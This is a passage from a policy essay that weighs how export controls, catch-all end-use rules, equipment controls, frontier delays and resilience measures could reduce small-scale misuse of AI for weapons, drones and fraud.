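Controls on equipment can also cover AI made for that equipment. Brockmann explains that the lists generally control software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. They also control technical information that a listed item needs to reach the performance for which it is controlled. Neither test involves training compute, so a tiny image-recognition model built for a listed military drone could need an export licence.

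It is hard to show what a model is for. According to SIPRI, basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet either test, but the purpose often becomes clearer as developers choose and label their training data. The labels on the Zhousidun pictures of warships, for example, suggested a military interest, but the dataset was on a public website, so the public-domain exemption would probably have covered it. A general model that recognises vehicles would also escape control, even if a buyer later adapted it for a weapon. Developers can send either kind abroad as a file, which customs officers never see.

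Brockmann suggests that governments state more clearly which uses of AI, such as fully autonomous weapons, should trigger controls, and consider adding sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to the Wassenaar lists. This would help most with companies that want to obey the law but don't know it applies to them.

#### Laboratory equipment

The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, keeps common export control lists of chemicals, pathogens and production equipment, including some machines that make DNA. An attacker needs equipment as well as information, so equipment controls can work no matter which AI model the attacker uses. If they halve the attacker's chance of getting the necessary equipment, they halve the overall chance of success, with or without AI.

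The trial of novices suggests that this could matter, since most participants failed even when given a laboratory and materials. But export controls apply only when equipment crosses a border. They don't affect someone who already works in a laboratory or buys from a domestic seller. People with training, who may gain the most from AI, are more likely to have such access.

### Catch-all rules

Rules on end uses avoid the problem of thresholds. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the American "catch-all" rules require anyone exporting an American product, program or piece of technology to get a licence if they know it will be used in developing, producing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or certain drones. A gaming card, a hobby drone and the weights of a small unpublished model could all need a licence under these rules.

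"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, and sellers can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. If a purchase looks suspicious, the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Officials can also warn a seller that a particular transaction needs a licence, and it then needs one regardless of what the seller believed before. The June order on Anthropic's models used this kind of power.

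Other rules restrict what Americans do rather than what they export. An American person or company may not support work on these weapons anywhere in the world, and support includes providing services and facilitating shipments. The rules apply even if the only software involved is foreign or open source, so an American who used a free Chinese model to help someone develop a biological weapon would be breaking export law. CSET argues that such rules don't raise the free-speech problem that requiring a license to publish does, because they restrict conduct rather than software.

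Catch-all rules already cover modest AI legally, but they depend on someone knowing about the harmful end use. A developer who posts weights on a public website does not know who will download them, and a shop that sells a gaming card rarely has reason to ask what it is for. Suppose that one buyer of such cards in 100,000 plans serious harm, and that sellers recognise that buyer but also wrongly suspect 1% of honest customers. They would then suspect about 1,000 honest people for every dangerous one. For a specialised laboratory instrument with one dangerous buyer in 500, the same error rate would lead sellers to suspect about five honest people for every dangerous one. Checks on buyers are therefore much more practical for specialised equipment than for consumer goods.

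According to CSET, American rules also can't reach foreigners abroad who use foreign products, or activities entirely within the United States that involve no foreign person. The rules cover a narrow range of end uses, which includes weapons of mass destruction and some military and intelligence work, but not criminals' fraud, fake intimate images or ransomware.

A listed company can get around controls on named buyers by ordering through an affiliate. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but it suspended the change within weeks. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

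### Chokepoints for open models

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of their models once they publish the weights. He still thinks export controls can work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that users can't easily avoid and that someone else can block, so how useful his argument is for modest AI depends on how many such steps remain between a published model and the harm.

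The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, are far too big for a gaming card, so most people who want to use them have to rent hardware or go through a company that hosts them. Those companies can check their customers and close accounts. Sharma reports that the US government was weighing both Entity List designations and liability for hosting Chinese models. Khawam's earlier reasoning about who exports a model's answers might extend to such hosts, although he deliberately excluded open-weight models from that article.

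None of this affects a model on a home computer, where the same person is both operator and user. The remaining chances to prevent misuse lie in the equipment and help that the person needs from others. A biological attack may require specialised supplies or an experienced colleague, which gives the supplier or colleague a chance to notice and refuse. A drone attack offers fewer such chances, because the drone is an ordinary consumer product. Export law may provide no way to stop fraud with a downloaded model, though banks and telephone companies can still block it.

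The controls differ in whom they reach and in whether they cover modest AI:

| Target | Who is reached | Is modest AI covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models' weights (AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded) | developers of the largest closed models | no |
| Hosted access (order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lifted) | foreign users of the named models | possible in law, but users can download a substitute |
| Large models in China's draft | Chinese exporters of leading, unpublished models | no |
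| Cyber tools in China's draft | Chinese exporters of unpublished tools | possibly |
| Software designed for listed military items | exporters of purpose-built, unpublished models | yes, whatever their size |
| Drones and laboratory equipment | exporters of listed equipment | not the AI itself; some laboratory equipment, but few hobby drones |
| Catch-all end uses | exporters who know of a weapons use or whom officials have warned, and Americans who help | yes, but only for certain weapons and military uses |

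## Whether this risk calls for wider export controls

The argument's fifth premise is that controls with lower thresholds or different targets would reduce the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. Some defenders of the present rules would answer that governments built these controls to slow rival states and limit what they can do on a large scale, so a rule that doesn't stop small-scale misuse is still working as intended.

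### What the controls are for

The history of the rules largely supports this objection. Officials justified the first chip controls by citing China's military modernisation, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns large amounts of computing power for companies from particular countries. Officials have also deliberately let small purchases through. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule would have required no licence for orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, which included most orders from universities and hospitals. At the H100's speed, that is more than twice the limit in the remote-access rule. Even the lower limit is far above what fraud on a home computer needs, so the Diffusion Rule's limit was clearly not set to stop such fraud.

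But officials have also justified the controls by pointing to the danger from amateurs and terrorists. The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and a Homeland Security finding that this applied to non-state groups as well as states. Yet the rule left everyone free to publish and download open-weight models. A government that justifies a rule partly by the danger from amateurs should be able to explain how the rule reduces that danger.

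This reply shows that the controls don't match their justification, but officials could fix that either by widening the controls or by no longer citing terrorism as a reason for them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that there had been very little clarity or agreement about what the chip controls were for. She attributed this to hostility to China, which was one of the few things people in Washington shared and let them support a policy that hurt China without deciding how to tell whether it was succeeding.

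People who want policy to address small-scale misuse disagree about whether to lower the performance thresholds, control dangerous capabilities and equipment instead, use frontier controls to gain time, or rely mainly on defence.

### Lowering the performance lines

The best argument for lower thresholds is that a fixed one covers fewer of the dangerous systems over time. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Frontier policies can concentrate on the few most expensive systems, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so a hardware rule aimed at one can keep up only if officials keep lowering the threshold.

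Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposals Toner was answering, come closest to this position. They want to keep catastrophically dangerous AI away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Their plan focuses on advanced chips, but pursuing the same goal for long would push the thresholds down. Gupta and Reddie's benchmarks could also push them down if a dangerous task turned out to run on cheaper hardware.

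The thresholds would have to fall quickly. If the computing needed for a given capability drops sixfold a year, a limit that starts at the remote-access rule's 12,000,000 TPP reaches the level of one RTX 5090 gaming card, at 6,700 TPP, after

ln(12,000,000 ÷ 6,700) ÷ ln 6 ≈ 4.2 years.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

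A lower threshold would be worth considering if some harmful task needed much more computing power than ordinary work but still fell below the current one. It would be a mistake if the harmful task also ran on uncontrolled hardware, or if ordinary users needed just as much computing power. Existing evidence on fraud, propaganda and drone vision counts against a lower threshold on both grounds. The large open models that can attack simulated networks need more hardware, but legitimate companies need the same hardware to run them.

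### Controlling capabilities, equipment and uses

Gupta and Reddie would base controls on AI's demonstrated capabilities. CNAS similarly wants the government to test Chinese open-weight models before deciding what to restrict. Khawam looks for chokepoints that remain after publication, and Brockmann wants governments to specify which military uses of AI should trigger controls.

Sytsma gives an economic reason for concentrating on equipment and other scarce inputs. As a capability gets cheaper, more people find it worth acquiring, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes them. Sytsma therefore favours enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of people to watch rises. Suppose 1,000 groups could use a dangerous model this year and the number doubles annually. After five years, officials would have 32,000 groups to check. If they instead checked the 50 companies that sell some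 necessary instrument, they would still have 50 to check, although each company may have more customers.

This approach also has drawbacks. Honest laboratories would face more paperwork and slower deliveries, and if a government acted alone, its country's suppliers would lose sales to foreign competitors. Testing takes skilled people and secure facilities, and its results can overstate or understate the risk. The tests would be a poor basis for licensing if models that did well on them were no more useful to real attackers than models that did badly. Equipment controls would lose most of their value if attackers could easily use unlisted substitutes.

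The fifth premise is most plausible in this form, but only where an attacker needs something uncommon from abroad. Some biological and chemical attacks probably meet that condition, but few small drone attacks do, and fraud doesn't.

### Buying time at the frontier

Keeping export controls at the frontier can reduce misuse indirectly, by delaying the spread of capabilities that are still new. Sytsma takes this view of what such controls can achieve, and Toner accepts a limited version of it. Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Good forecasts can give them a head start:

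time to prepare = date of wide availability − date defenders see the capability coming.

Governments and companies can therefore gain time by keeping new models private for a while, which pushes the first date back, or by running trials of how much AI helps novices, which brings the second forward. In 2025 Toner thought the warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial of novices that summer found little measurable benefit from AI, which suggests that the warning was usefully early.

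How long attackers must wait for a frontier capability depends on their hardware. For hacking, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, but someone limited to a gaming graphics card probably has to wait longer. A few months can be enough to repair software, because a software company can write a fix within days and send it to millions of computers. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to allow time for such repairs.

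The repair protects only those who install it, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-run companies repair half of their remaining vulnerable machines each month and hospitals repair a tenth. After six months, the companies would have about 2% (0.5⁶) of those machines left to repair, but the hospitals would still have about 53% (0.9⁶) and would need far more time.

Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, after an extraordinary effort. Producing enough doses for the world took much longer. Before an attack, researchers may not know which pathogen to prepare for. In a few months, a government could stockpile protective equipment or tighten checks on DNA orders, but Toner's more ambitious suggestions, such as a universal flu vaccine and factories that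 can quickly scale up production, would take years.

Defences against drones fall somewhere in between. In a few months a city could probably equip and train a team to protect an airport or a large event, but it could not protect every school, station and market.

Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that train frontier models. The controls also reduce chip sales and give China a stronger incentive to make its own chips. It is unclear how much they delay open models, which would trail the frontier somewhat anyway while leading companies keep their best models private. The argument that controls give defenders more time would be weak if open models caught up just as fast without them, or if defenders did nothing with the extra months. Nor can the controls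 delay harms that have already spread, such as voice cloning and fake intimate images.

### Defence and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a policy that depends on restricting access to those models will eventually fail. They also think institutions need serious reform to cope, and do not claim that society will adapt by itself.

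Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. Better defences help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI. When worms began to spread over the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes, while governments left access to computers unrestricted.

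They also argue that enforcement would have to keep getting harsher. To keep a capability from the public, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They consider chip controls modest by comparison, but think these do little to prevent wide access because publicly available models are at most a few months behind.

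Others reached similar conclusions earlier or through different arguments. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what AI can do, which leaves room for some controls. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the outcome will resemble fraud prevention more than arms control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes AI that learns what normal activity looks like and quickly flags anomalies, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs.

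The main objection is that some attacks favour the attacker. A defender may have to stop every attempt, while an attacker needs only one success. If defences stop 99% of attempts and there are 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Stopping 99 in 100 attempts at credit-card fraud would be an excellent result, but if 1 in 100 attempts to start a pandemic succeeded, it could be a catastrophe. Resilience measures such as early detection and protective equipment can limit the damage after an attack succeeds, but they come too late for the first people who die. Resilience also does little for someone once fake nude pictures of them are circulating.

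Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this. When internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds brought down leading websites, and attackers had the advantage for a time. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk again. They also admit that the US government is poor at the sustained funding and coordination that resilience requires, which makes a quick order against a few AI companies tempting. Toner, who also puts defence first, warns that defence may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years.

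Supporters of resilience should therefore say what would change their minds. If well-funded defenders with access to the best models kept falling further behind attackers with weaker ones, that would be strong evidence against their position. The record for software is mixed so far. The number of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks has increased, but much more slowly than the number discovered. Biology has no comparable record, and waiting for one would be reckless, so the case for keeping some controls on dangerous materials doesn't require proof that defence has failed.

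### When everything happens in one country

Suppose an American downloads a free model, runs it on a gaming graphics card and buys a drone from a local shop. Nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives anything, so there is normally no export to license. Even the June order on Anthropic's models concerned access by foreign nationals. Wider export controls might make this equipment harder to get in other countries, but the useful measures in this case are domestic.

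Purchase screening works best for goods that few people need. A company that makes DNA to order can check the requested sequence and the customer, whichever AI model the customer used. Toner and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay both recommend such screening, and the 2023 executive order, since revoked, included rules on it. Screening everyone who buys a gaming card or a hobby drone would wrongly flag far more people, for the reasons given earlier about catch-all rules.

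Monitoring by AI providers has nearly the opposite strengths. It can cover millions of users without involving equipment sellers, and it may reveal a plan before anyone buys anything. But it doesn't work for models run on private computers. Many people still use hosted models, and the largest open models usually need rented hardware, so the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* overstates the problem when it says that capable local models have ended detection of misuse for weapons of mass destruction. Its claim does hold for a model small enough to run at home, which is the case at issue.

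Banks can hold an unusual payment, check whether the account belongs to the named recipient, or make the customer confirm the transfer in another way, all without knowing how a fraudster wrote a message. If such checks had prevented 5% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, they would have saved about $1.04 billion, more than the $893 million lost in all complaints that mentioned AI. The checks would also delay some honest payments, and criminals would look for payment methods with fewer checks. Fake intimate images usually involve no payment, so victims depend on laws against making and sharing them and on websites that remove them quickly.

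Counter-drone law determines where people may fly and who may stop an unauthorized drone. Police need clear authority to do so, since jamming a signal can disrupt other people's equipment and a falling drone can injure someone. These laws apply equally to piloted and self-guided drones, but jamming works much better against piloted ones. Jammers would work well against the drones in past plots, but police who invest only in jammers will be badly prepared for the self-guided drones that small image-recognition models make possible.
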